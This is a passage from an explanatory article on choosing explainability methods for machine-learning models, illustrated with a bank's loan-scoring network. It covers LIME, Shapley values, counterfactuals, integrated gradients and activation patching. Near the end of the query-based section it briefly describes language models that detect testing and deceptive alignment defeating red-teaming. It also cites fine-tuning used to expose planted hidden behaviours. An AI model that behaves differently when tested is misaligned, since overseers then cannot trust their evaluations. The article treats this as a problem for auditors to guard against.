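# Choosing an explainability method: model access, hypotheses and labelled data, joint or post-hoc explanation, and one-time or continuous use

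## What explanation methods do and how they differ

Explanation methods are procedures for finding out why a machine-learning model produces its outputs. People need them because training sets thousands or billions of numbers inside many of the most accurate models, and nobody can tell from reading those numbers why a particular input leads to a particular output. The field that develops these methods is called explainable AI. The methods differ in what they require and what they return, and one that works well for one purpose can be useless for another.

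A bank, for example, might score loan applications with a neural network. The network uses about forty facts about an applicant, such as income, existing debt and years in the current job, to estimate the probability of default. The bank refuses the loan if that probability is above a cut-off. Four people want an explanation of this model.

The applicant has just been refused and wants to know what in her file led to the decision, and preferably what she could change. Accuracy alone will not satisfy her. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that an explanation can match the model's behaviour perfectly and still be useless if it calls for a change of age or race.

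An outside auditor wants to know whether the model treats one group of applicants worse than another across all applications. The bank might only let her submit test applications. Her finding has to hold up if the bank's lawyers challenge it, so a method whose answer changes with an arbitrary setting is of little use to her. Moshkovitz and colleagues therefore put robustness first for regulatory audits and speed of computation first for interactive debugging.

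The developer of the loan scorer has the whole model and its training data, and worries about faults that nobody has thought of yet. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Camburu, 2020) describes neural networks that predicted which pneumonia patients were in danger much better than older methods did. In their training data, however, patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die, because hospitals knew these patients were at higher risk and treated them faster and more attentively. The developer suspects that her data may contain a similarly misleading pattern, but does not know where to look.

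The operator monitors the model in service. It processes thousands of applications a day, too many for him to read an explanation of each. He needs a signal that takes little compute and picks out the few that deserve a second look, for instance because they are out-of-distribution, meaning of a kind that the training data did not contain.

People often choose an explanation method for reasons other than need. Moshkovitz and colleagues asked 34 researchers and practitioners about one of their recent projects. Of these, 52.9% said they were guided by ease of implementation or good documentation, 47.1% by popularity, and 29.4% by rigorous research behind the method. Eight of the 34 said they had not known which method to choose. The sample is small, and satisfied users may have been more likely to reply.

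### The material an explanation draws on

A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic steps, mostly multiplications and additions. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Training sets them, and they then stay the same for every applicant. The activations are the intermediate results, which depend on the applicant's file. The first layer of the network turns the file into a row of numbers, and each later layer computes a new row from the previous one.

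A gradient measures how fast the default score would change if one number, such as the applicant's income or a single activation, changed slightly while everything else stayed the same. A computer can calculate gradients exactly if it has the model's weights. An investigator without the weights can only approximate the gradient for an input, by changing that input slightly and querying the model again.

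Labelled data are examples that come with the answer attached. The bank trained the scorer on labels it already had, which record whether past borrowers repaid, but an explanation method may need different labels. For example, testing whether the network registers self-employment requires files marked to show whether each borrower was self-employed, which the bank may never have recorded.

### One decision or the whole model

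A local explanation covers a single output, such as the decision to refuse an applicant, while a global explanation covers how the model behaves in general. The applicant needs a local explanation, and the auditor needs a global one. Researchers have mostly worked on local explanations. *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues, 2020) found them in 46 of the 50 papers it reviewed, though it selected papers that justify predictions, which favours local explanations.

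Global explanations are harder to get right. Camburu writes that a common approach is to train a readable model, such as a decision tree, to imitate the opaque one. But a readable model is unlikely to reproduce every irregularity of a large network, so the tree may summarize the scoring model fairly and still be wrong about the applicant who asked for an explanation.

Explanations of single predictions can also be combined to explain the whole model. Shapley values divide one prediction among the inputs. *Explainability methods overview*, a Carpentries Incubator teaching page, describes how averaging the sizes of these values over many applicants ranks the inputs for the whole model. Some explanations cover a group of cases rather than one case or the whole model. The same page reproduces rules that researchers extracted from a model of loan data. One rule, that the model predicts a bad loan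 when the applicant's FICO credit score is below 650, covers a large group of applicants but doesn't explain predictions for anyone else.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Suppose the bank's letter to the applicant gives low income as the reason for the refusal. Any loan officer would find the letter reasonable, but income may have hardly affected the score, and her postcode may have determined the outcome.

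*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility from faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's real basis for the prediction.

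An explanation can help people make better decisions without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a hypothetical system that highlights words in a text. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users find the content words more convincing, so they trust the model more when it is right and do better at their task, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

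*Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes Camburu's warning not to confuse a faithful explanation with a correct argument for solving the task. A credit expert might make an impeccable case for refusing the loan without having looked at the model. A faithful explanation of a badly trained scorer will describe bad reasons, which is what the developer wants to see.

Nobody can directly observe a model's decision process and compare an explanation with it, so researchers measure faithfulness by proxies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) treats the validation of faithfulness as an open problem, since the proxies rest on different assumptions and their results can vary between tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg think strict faithfulness is probably unattainable, because an explanation simplifies the model and so loses information. It is more sensible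 to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given model, task or region of inputs. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 23.5% of users had either not evaluated faithfulness or assumed it.

### Four choices

Investigators often cannot choose how much access they have to a model. A black-box method needs only to send inputs to the model and read its outputs, while a white-box method reads or changes the weights, activations or gradients. Camburu notes that black-box methods apply more widely and take less adapting to each new model, but can pick up correlations between inputs and predictions that do not reflect the model's inner workings. This is because two models with identical behaviour may compute it in radically different ways, one from sound features and another from a brittle shortcut, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026)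 stresses. A black-box method cannot tell the two models apart using queries on which they agree.

By querying the model, the auditor can prove that a failure exists if she finds an application that triggers it, but she cannot prove that there are no failures. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues that thoroughly understanding the computations inside a model would also provide evidence that failures are absent, but concedes that nobody yet knows how to carry out such an analysis at scale. This advantage of white-box access is therefore still largely unrealized. Barez and colleagues also describe analyzing a model's internals as costly and often incomplete.

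The next choice depends on whether the investigator already has a hypothesis. In hypothesis testing, she checks whether the model represents or uses something she named in advance. This often requires labelled data. A probe, for example, is a small classifier trained on activations to predict a labelled property. In bottom-up analysis, she extracts structure from the model first and interprets it afterwards. A sparse autoencoder does this extraction without labels, by rewriting activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends labelled methods for testing hypotheses and label-free ones for generating them, since a search without labels imposes fewer of the researcher's preconceptions on the model. A person or another language model must still interpret the resulting features,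 and some are hard to interpret.

Feature attribution scores each part of an input by its contribution to the output. The investigator does not need a hypothesis about which factor matters, but the method can only identify inputs. If a loan-scoring model combines postcode and job title into something like a guess at ethnicity, the scores for postcode and job title will not reveal that guess.

The third choice is whether to produce the explanation with the prediction or separately. A joint explanation comes from the same process that produces the prediction. For example, a concept bottleneck model first predicts human-named concepts, such as "unstable income", and then computes its output from them. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate operation on a model that wasn't built to provide one. A bank already using a scoring model would generally have to retrain or replace it to get joint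 explanations.

Camburu observes that post-hoc methods do not change a model's predictions, whereas building an explanation into the model changes how it trains. This can reduce accuracy, but it raised accuracy on a test of commonsense question answering. Joint explanations are not guaranteed to be faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg insist that researchers should test the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" by the same standards they apply to post-hoc explanations.

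The last difference is how often the method runs. A developer can spend weeks of computing time on a single study, but a monitor that runs on every application must use very little each time and work on inputs that nobody anticipated. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* proposes using fast, limited monitors to check everything and pass doubtful cases to slower, more reliable ones. Barez and colleagues point out that when a model's weights change after deployment, the results of a one-time study no longer describe the model that is running.

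### How far the choices are independent

These choices are mostly independent of one another. For example, the auditor can test a precise hypothesis without opening the model. She submits pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and compares the scores. She needs no weights, and no labels beyond the two values she entered for sex. If the scores match, the scorer ignores that field in the cases she tried, though it may still infer sex from other fields. Carefully varying prompts can test hypotheses about language models in a similar way. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* counts this as a real source of understanding, although it concentrates on methods that use internals.

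A white-box tool can serve one study or run on every request. For example, the developer might train a probe that detects from the activations whether an applicant is self-employed. She can apply it once to last year's files and write up the result, or the operator can apply it to each application as it arrives. Running the probe continuously adds little computation, because the main network has already done most of the processing. But the probe must then meet a stricter standard, because an error rate that is harmless in a study may produce more false alarms than the operator can handle.

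Joint explanation methods differ in the labels they need. Some of the models that Camburu reviews learn to explain from explanations supplied as training data. Others learn from the correct answers alone. One example is a network that selects a short part of the input and predicts from only that part.

These choices are not fully independent. Access is listed first because exact gradients and open search through a model's activations both require white-box access.

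### Two ambiguous terms

"Black box" has two meanings in the literature. Carpentries Incubator uses it for techniques that need only query access. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021) uses it for models whose complexity hides their logic, such as deep networks, regardless of who has access to them. Danilevsky and colleagues likewise apply "white box" to decision trees and logistic regression, which people can read. A model can be a black box in one sense but not the other. A large language model with downloadable weights is a black box in the sense of Bodria and colleagues, even though white-box methods have full access to it. A decision tree behind a bank's web form is easy to understand in principle, but an outsider can only query it. From here on, "black-box" and "white-box" describe the access a method uses, and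 "opaque" describes a model whose workings people cannot follow.

"Post-hoc" can mean after training or after the prediction. For Camburu, a post-hoc method explains a model that is already trained and fixed. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) also divides the field by when researchers intervene, separating the design of interpretable models from later explanation of a model's behaviour. Danilevsky and colleagues call an explanation post-hoc if it requires an additional operation after the model has made its prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg list a 2019 question-answering system by Rajani and colleagues under post-hoc text generation, while Camburu lists it among self-explanatory models. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* contrasts post-hoc study of a finished model with "developmental" study of a model during training.

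An explanation is post-hoc if it comes from a separate operation on a model that was not built to provide it, regardless of when that operation runs. A probe that reads the loan scorer's activations is therefore post-hoc even if it runs before the network has finished computing the score. If a model is trained to justify itself and writes its justification in the same run as the answer, the explanation is joint, even though it follows the answer.

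## Explaining a model from its inputs and outputs alone

The auditor of the bank's loan model can learn a lot just by submitting applications and reading the decisions. Her methods range from comparing two applications by hand to running automated searches for hours.

### Changing one thing at a time

Suppose the model reads the whole application form, including the name, and the auditor suspects that the name affects decisions. She makes two copies of each of 1,000 forms, identical except that one has a name typical of the majority population and the other has a name typical of a minority. The model makes the same decision on both copies in 910 pairs. It approves only the copy with the majority name in 60 pairs, and only the copy with the minority name in 30 pairs.

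McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no outcomes, uses only the 90 pairs in which the decision flipped, because the 910 matching pairs carry no information about which names do better. If flips were equally likely in either direction, about 45 would go each way. The test statistic is the squared difference between the two counts divided by their sum, which is (60 − 30)²/90 = 10. If there were no bias in either direction, a value at least this large would occur in about two audits out of a thousand (p ≈ 0.002).

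If the model always gives the same answer to the same form, the change of name caused all 90 flips, because nothing else changed. Even one flip would have shown that names can affect its decisions. The test also shows that the advantage for majority names is too large to attribute to chance. The net effect is 30 decisions in 1,000, or three percentage points.

The result doesn't show which property of the names matters. The model may have learned to treat them as a sign of ethnicity, but it may also react to their length, or to how rarely they occurred in the training data. The auditor can test these possibilities with further pairs, for example by comparing common majority names with rare ones. She should also use many names. If she used only ten minority names, one odd name could account for most of the 60 flips, and the p-value would be too small because the pairs would not be independent.

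Language models often add randomness to their answers, so some decisions flip even when the two forms are identical. The auditor can measure this by submitting the same form twice. Random flips should be equally common in both directions, so they don't explain a split of 60 to 30. But because of them, she can no longer attribute any particular refusal to the name.

### LIME: fitting a simple model around one decision

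A paired test requires a hypothesis about which input mattered, but the refused applicant has some forty facts in her file and doesn't know which of them counted against her. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which varies many parts of the input at once and then works out which ones made a difference.

The method first describes the input as a set of switches. In a text, each switch turns one word on or off, and in an image it shows or greys out a patch of similar pixels. LIME then turns off random combinations of switches, queries the model on each altered input, and fits a simple linear model $g$ to the answers. The fit minimizes

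$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2,$$

where $x$ is the original input, $z$ an altered one, $z'$ its list of switches, and $f(z)$ the output of the model under study. The weight $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$ shrinks as the distance $D$ from the original grows, so inputs close to the original count most. The user limits $g$ to a few parts of the input, often ten or fewer. Their coefficients are the explanation.

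Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME with 5,000 altered inputs to explain a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining a prediction from an image network took about ten minutes. They also tested LIME on models simple enough that they knew which features each one used, and it recovered more than 90% of those features on average.

In another experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. Every wolf in its 20 training photographs stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to detect snow. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong. Before seeing explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a feature it might be using. After seeing the patches LIME highlighted, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. This was a favourable case because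 the fault was easy to see once a patch of background was highlighted.

LIME can only explain a prediction in terms of the features it switches on and off. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". No combination of greyed-out patches will reveal that rule, because the tone belongs to the whole image. A linear fit also fails if the model is strongly non-linear even close to the input, though a large fitting error gives some warning of this.

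LIME's random sampling is another concern. Ribeiro and colleagues consider the method fairly robust to sampling noise because of the distance weights, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that LIME explanations carry several kinds of uncertainty that users should not overlook. An easy precaution is to rerun LIME with a different random seed. If the leading features change, the user needs more samples or should not rely on the ranking.

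### Shapley values: dividing a score among the inputs

LIME's distance weights are a matter of judgement, and different weights can give different explanations. Shapley values replace that judgement with a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a family of methods based on this rule.

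A model might predict the probability of default from two features, a recent missed payment (A) and a large existing debt (B). It predicts 0.2 with neither feature, 0.5 with A alone, 0.3 with B alone and 0.9 with both. The contribution of A depends on whether it is added before or after B. Adding A first raises the output by 0.3 (from 0.2 to 0.5), and adding it after B raises the output by 0.6 (from 0.3 to 0.9). The Shapley value of A is the average of these increases, 0.45. For B, the increases are 0.1 when it is added first and 0.4 when it is added after A, so its Shapley value is 0.25. The two values sum to 0.7, the difference between the prediction with both features (0.9) and with neither (0.2).

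With more features, the rule averages over every order in which they could arrive:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big].$$

Here $F$ is the set of all features, $S$ is any subset without feature $i$, and $f(S)$ is the output when only the features in $S$ are known. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$.

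Lundberg and Lee show that this is the only additive division with three properties. The base value and the scores add up to the model's output. A feature that is absent from the input gets a score of zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before with every combination of the other features, its score does not fall.

The Shapley scores are unique, but they do not show whether features interact. In the example, A raises the risk by 0.3 on its own and B by 0.1, and the risk rises by another 0.3 only when they occur together. The Shapley rule gives each feature half of that extra amount, so A scores 0.45 and B scores 0.25. A model with no interaction, in which A always added 0.45 and B always added 0.25, would get the same scores.

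Camburu also points out that a prediction often has more than one correct explanation in terms of features. Some methods calculate Shapley values, while others search for a minimal sufficient subset, a smallest set of features that is enough to produce the decision. If the bank refuses loans at a predicted risk of 0.4 or more, the missed payment alone is enough for refusal because it raises the risk to 0.5. That explanation leaves out the debt, which still has a Shapley value of 0.25.

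Exact Shapley values quickly become impractical to compute as the number of features grows. Each feature can be in or out, so 20 features give 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 subsets, and the loan model's 40 features give more than a trillion. Sampling avoids most of this work by adding the features one by one in a random order, recording each change in the output, and averaging each feature's changes over many orders. One pass through 20 features takes 21 evaluations, so 1,000 random orders take 21,000, about a fiftieth of the full count. The resulting estimates are noisy, and halving the noise takes four times as many orders.

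Kernel SHAP, a version that Lundberg and Lee designed for any model, usually needs fewer model evaluations for the same accuracy. It fits a weighted linear model, as LIME does, but takes the weights from a formula that makes the coefficients equal the Shapley values. With 20 features, a subset containing one feature gets nearly 50,000 times the weight of a subset containing ten.

The term $f(S)$ raises another difficulty. Most models cannot process an input with missing features, so SHAP fills them in and averages the results. The usual shortcut draws the missing values from other borrowers as if features were independent. This can create an impossible borrower, such as a 23-year-old who has spent thirty years in her current job, and the model's output for that borrower then affects the explanation.

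The alternative is to draw only values that fit the known features, but this can credit inputs the model doesn't use. If the file lists both monthly and annual income and the model uses only the annual figure, the two share the credit equally because each reveals the other. With correlated features, a user has to choose between this problem and testing the model on people who could not exist.

### What attribution scores cannot establish

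Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for flexible models, knowing how much a feature added to a score is not enough to infer how changing that feature would change the score. An applicant who sees that her income added 0.1 to her risk score will probably conclude that earning more would lower it, although the attribution does not justify that conclusion.

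A SHAP score doesn't tell a loan applicant how her predicted risk would change if she earned slightly more. Suppose a model uses only income, predicts a risk of 0.4 for her, and predicts 0.3 on average for past borrowers. SHAP scores must add up to the difference between her prediction and the average, so income, the only feature, gets a score of 0.1. The score would be the same whether a slightly higher income raised or lowered her predicted risk, because it compares her prediction with the average for borrowers whose incomes may be far from hers.

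The theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores sum to the gap between the prediction and the average prediction over some comparison data. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate effects of its features, each feature gets the score it would get alone. SHAP has both properties, and so does integrated gradients, which needs access to gradients.

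Bilodeau and colleagues construct two models that receive the same score for a feature, although a small increase in that feature raises one model's output and lowers the other's. They can do this for any two ways the output might respond to small changes in the feature. A user who sees only the score cannot tell the models apart, and no rule for reading the scores can guarantee better results than random guessing. The proof requires some comparison data outside the range of changes in question and a class of models rich enough to include simple piecewise linear functions. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second condition.

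This may be a worst case that real training doesn't produce, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained small networks on five tabular and three image datasets and compared the scores with the networks' actual responses to small changes. They tested whether the scores showed if raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was near chance on images. The image result is weaker evidence about SHAP, because the number of pixels forced the researchers to use a coarse approximation.

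Mistakes of this kind can have practical consequences. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took near-zero Shapley values as evidence that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the measured survival benefit, although near-zero values don't establish this.

The theorem still leaves several valid ways to examine a model. SHAP scores, by definition, divide the difference between one prediction and the average prediction among the features. If the model is linear, the scores also describe its behaviour correctly. For very small changes to the input, the gradient correctly describes how the output changes. A user who wants to know what happens when a feature changes can change it and query the model.

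Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many queries it takes to test whether changing a feature affects the output of a model whose output cannot change faster than its input. If changing a feature by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%, their formula implies that five random queries will detect this with a probability of about 92%, and without false alarms. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together, and is roughly 20,000 for ten features. Someone with only query access to an opaque model may have no good way to check the assumed limit on how fast the output can change.

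### Counterfactuals and rules

A counterfactual explanation takes this direct approach by showing the applicant an input similar to hers that gets a different decision. A program searches for the smallest change that brings the predicted risk below the cut-off. It might report that the bank would have approved the loan if her existing debt had been 9,000 instead of 12,000. Anyone can verify this with one query. In a text example from Bodria and colleagues, the film review "The movie is not that bad" counts as positive, and deleting "not" makes it negative.

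The search has to consider combinations of changes. Ribeiro and colleagues compared LIME with a procedure that removed one feature at a time, and that procedure did poorly on decision trees because a single change often had no effect on the prediction. Most decisions also have many counterfactuals. The applicant might get the loan with less debt, a higher income or a smaller change in both, and a program that returns only the nearest option may give her one she cannot achieve. Of the methods Bodria and colleagues survey, DiCE returns several different options, and FACE prioritises changes that pass through regions where real data are common. The user can also rule out changes to age or other fixed facts.

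A counterfactual describes how the model responds to different inputs, which may not match what happens when the applicant acts on it. If she takes a second job to raise her income, her "years in current job" may fall to zero, making her new application different from the one the program tested. The bank may also have replaced the model before she applies again.

Anchors, a 2018 method from the group that developed LIME, explains a decision with a rule such as "missed payment in the last year and debt above 10,000". When the rule holds, the model should almost always make the same decision, whatever the other features are. The program builds the rule one condition at a time. At each step, it draws random values for the remaining features and queries the model to estimate how often the decision stays the same. A rule qualifies once that share reaches a target such as 95%. Among the rules that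 qualify, the program chooses one that applies to many inputs.

Unlike a list of LIME coefficients, an anchor specifies where it applies. But its 95% is an estimate: if 190 of 200 sampled applications are still refused, the true share could easily be three points higher or lower. The estimate also depends on how the program samples the features that the anchor doesn't fix, so unrealistic combinations distort it, as they do SHAP values.

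### Images and generated text

The methods so far explain a score or decision about one input. Someone using an online image classifier may instead want to know what it has learned about a whole class, without having any of its training images. Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues (2026) developed *UNBOX* for this purpose.

UNBOX searches for a description in words. An image generator turns a short text prompt into a picture, and the classifier returns its probability for the target class. A program compares this probability with recent ones and issues a plain instruction, such as to keep going with small adjustments or to try a different subject. One language model suggests how to change the prompt and another rewrites it. The program also tests single words from successful prompts and reports the five that produce the highest probabilities.

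On 30 ImageNet classes, Carnemolla and colleagues measured how similar UNBOX's words were in meaning to the class names. For ResNet50, an older type of image network, UNBOX scored 0.64, while CLIPDissect, a white-box method that uses the model's weights and a set of images, scored 0.77. For a vision transformer, UNBOX scored 0.49 and CLIPDissect 0.27. Random words scored 0.03. When the researchers used the words to match validation images, another white-box method, WWW, scored higher than UNBOX on both networks, with 0.66 against 0.56 for ResNet50 and 0.63 against 0.43 for the vision transformer.

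These similarity scores are hard to interpret because UNBOX is also meant to find what a classifier has learned wrongly. For the class "snorkel", ResNet50 often responded to water, waves and marine animals. A description that reports this is useful but less similar to the class name, a problem that Carnemolla and colleagues recognize. A low score may therefore reflect either a biased classifier or a failed search. They also inspected heat maps to see what the classifier was responding to, but those maps require access to its internals.

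The search can take just over four hours per class, because each step takes about 15 seconds on two H100 processors and the program allows up to 1,000 steps. It needs the probabilities, since the winning label alone gives almost no indication of whether a step improved the result. It also works poorly for cues that are hard to put into words, such as the dense foliage in many photographs of howler monkeys.

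LIME and Kernel SHAP need only outputs from the model, so they can operate in a black-box setting, although Carnemolla and colleagues state that LIME and SHAP cannot. They differ from UNBOX in that they need an input and explain one prediction at a time, while UNBOX describes a class without any starting data.

Generated text raises other problems. A language model produces its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so an attribution method can explain only one token per run. Words also depend heavily on their neighbours. *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2024) describes two adaptations of SHAP: HEDGE, which groups words that interact strongly, and SyntaxShap, which forms its subsets according to the sentence's grammatical structure.

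Neither adaptation removes the effect of chance. If the language model picks each token at random from a list of likely ones, changing the random seed can change the token and therefore the explanation. Amara and colleagues suggest explaining the probabilities of all the likely tokens instead of the single token that was picked.

Alterations are also harder to control in text. Deleting a word shifts the position of every later word, which can affect the explanation whether or not the deleted word's meaning mattered. Replacing the word avoids the shift but requires choosing a replacement. In "My sister went to the park and saw a", changing "park" to "school" will lead to a different continuation than changing it to "basement". Amara and colleagues consider how to choose the replacement an unsolved question.

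### When queries are not enough

These methods are the sensible place to start for many purposes, since they work even on commercial services and most need no labelled data. An auditor can run the same paired test on a decision tree, a neural network and a language model, compare the results, and repeat the test after a model update.

A query-based method is easy to set up but can be expensive to run. A LIME explanation with 5,000 queries costs five dollars if the service charges a tenth of a cent per query. The bank's operator, with 3,000 applications a day, would need 15 million extra evaluations a day to explain them all.

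The auditor should be especially careful with methods that rely on heavily altered inputs, because a model's outputs for half-empty forms may have little relation to its outputs for real ones. Someone who wants to hide how a model works can exploit this difference to produce a misleading explanation. This is less of a problem for paired tests, because both copies can be realistic applications.

A more basic problem is that queries reveal only the behaviour they trigger. If the auditor submits 1,000 randomly chosen applications and sees no failure, she can be 95% confident that the failure rate on applications of that kind is below about 0.3%. But 10,000 random queries will still miss a fault that affects one application in 100,000 nine times out of ten. A targeted test would find the fault immediately, but only if somebody had thought to run that test.

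This reasoning also assumes that the model responds to a test as it would to any other input. A loan scorer does so unless someone builds it to do otherwise, but a language model may detect that it is being tested. Barez and colleagues warn that red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, is not robust to deceptive alignment, where a model only appears to share its developers' aims. In that case, the results describe how the model behaves when tested, and more queries of the same kind will not correct them. Copying queries from real traffic makes the tests harder to recognize, but testers cannot confirm from the outputs alone that the model failed to recognize them.

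## Explaining a model with access to its weights and activations

The developer of the loan scorer can read every number the network computes, change one and rerun the rest of the computation, or look up the past borrowers in its training data. She doesn't have to infer how the model works from its answers. But she may not find more faults this way than a skilled tester who can only send queries.

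### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, by Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues, describes several kinds of access beyond querying a model. Grey-box access gives a partial view of the internals, such as output probabilities or some activations. White-box access covers all weights, activations and gradients, and allows fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples. Outside-the-box access covers the training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

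| What the investigator has | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Answers to queries | Paired tests, LIME, sampled Shapley values, hand-written attacks |
| Output probabilities | Attacks guided by small changes in probability, comparing the predictions of two models |
| Activations she can read | Probes, sparse autoencoders |
| Activations she can also change | Activation patching, steering (adding a chosen vector to the activations) |
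| Gradients | Integrated gradients, gradient-guided attacks |
| Fine-tuning | Searching for abilities that earlier training suppressed |
| Training data | Data audits and, together with gradients, influence functions |

One kind of access to a model does not always come with another. For example, OpenAI has let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 without showing them its weights. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that even white-box access typically does not include the training data.

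A model's developer usually has everything listed in the table. Anyone who downloads an open-weight language model has everything except, in most cases, the training data. Customers of a commercial service get the model's answers, and sometimes its probabilities or the ability to fine-tune it. A bank that buys its scoring model from a vendor may have no more access than these customers. As of January 2024, Casper and colleagues knew of no voluntary outside audit of a leading proprietary model that had used more than queries and limited documents such as model cards.

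Fine-tuning can test a suspicion that queries have failed to confirm. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) trains 3–25% of a model's parameters to produce a suspected behaviour and measures how much training this takes. Models that already have the behaviour need fewer steps. The method distinguished seven models with planted behaviours from the original model, Qwen3-14B. If the investigator trains too many parameters, the difference disappears. She also has to name the behaviour in advance, so the method cannot generate hypotheses.

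### Integrated gradients

Suppose a model's predicted risk rises with an applicant's debt up to a certain level and then stays flat, as in $f(x) = \min(x, 1)$. For an applicant with a debt of $x = 2$, the gradient is 0 because slightly more or less debt doesn't change the prediction. A developer who used the gradient as an attribution score would conclude that debt did not matter, although the predicted risk is 1 and would be 0 with no debt.

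Integrated gradients, a method from 2017, avoids this by looking at the whole path from a reference input, the baseline, to the actual one. The score of feature $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(b + \alpha(x-b)\big)\,d\alpha,$$

where $b$ is the baseline and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The integral is the average gradient along the straight line between them, and the factor in front is the distance travelled.

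In the example, the baseline is a debt of 0. The gradient is 1 as the debt rises from 0 to 1 and 0 as it rises from 1 to 2, so the average gradient is 1/2. Multiplying this by the distance from the baseline, which is 2, gives a score of 1. This equals $f(2) - f(0)$. With several features, the scores always add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline.

A computer approximates the average gradient by calculating the gradient at perhaps 50 evenly spaced points. Each calculation gives the gradients for all inputs at once, so explaining the effects of forty facts about an applicant takes about as long as explaining the effect of one, but sampled Shapley values need more queries as the number of features grows.

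The gradient of 0 and the score of 1 are both correct. The gradient is 0 because a small repayment won't lower the applicant's risk. She would have to cut her debt by more than half before her risk fell at all. The score of 1 compares her with someone who has no debt. This is a simple case of the problem that Bilodeau and colleagues proved exists for complete and linear methods.

The score also depends on the baseline. If the developer uses a typical borrower with a debt of 1.5 as the baseline, the path crosses only the flat part of the curve and the score is 0. In an image, a black baseline gives every black pixel a score of 0, even if the model relies on the black areas, because these pixels do not change along the path. For text, the method works on the rows of numbers that represent the words, and a point halfway between two rows usually corresponds to no word. The model then processes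 inputs unlike its training data, much as SHAP can make it score impossible borrowers.

### Activation patching

Activation patching tests which internal computations affect an output. The investigator copies an activation from one run of the model into another and measures how the output changes.

She starts with two inputs that differ in the way she wants to study, in this case two loan applications that are identical except that one lists a recent missed payment. The model predicts a risk of 0.6 for the application with the missed payment and 0.2 for the other.

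1. She runs the file without the missed payment and saves all the activations.
2. She runs the file with the missed payment, but when the computation reaches a chosen activation, she overwrites it with the saved value.
3. The later layers compute the rest of the result from the altered activation.
4. She compares the new output with the original 0.6.

If the risk falls to 0.3, the replacement has removed 0.3 of the 0.4 difference, or 75%. She then repeats this for other activations to find where in the network the missed payment has its effect. Patching shows whether changing an activation changes the output, whereas a probe could show only that the activation carries information about the missed payment, which the model might not use.

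Each combination of layer and token needs its own run, so a 20-token prompt in an 80-layer language model requires 1,600 runs for a single pair of prompts. A faster approximation multiplies the difference between the two activations by the gradient, which covers every location in a few passes. It can miss an important activation where the response is flat, just as the plain gradient missed the debt in the previous example.

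Patching one activation at a time can also miss redundant ones. Suppose two activations, $a$ and $b$, are both 1 if there was a missed payment and 0 otherwise, and the model computes the risk as $0.2 + 0.4\max(a, b)$. In the run with a missed payment, overwriting either activation alone with 0 leaves the risk at 0.6 because the other is still 1. The investigator might conclude that neither matters, although overwriting both would lower the risk to 0.2. If she instead copies a 1 into either activation in the run without a missed payment, the risk rises to 0.6. Patching in both directions and in groups is therefore worthwhile.

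A patched run can combine activations that no real input would produce together, and this odd combination may affect the output. The result also applies only to the pair of inputs she tested, so she needs to test many pairs before she can claim to have found how the model handles missed payments in general.

### Influence functions

Sometimes the developer wants to know which training examples led to an output. If the scorer gives suspiciously low risks to applicants from one town, the cause may be a batch of wrongly recorded loans. She could remove one past borrower from the training data, retrain the model and see how the score changes, but testing each of 100,000 borrowers this way would mean retraining it 100,000 times.

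Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. If $z$ is one of $N$ training examples, removing it changes the output for input $x$ by approximately

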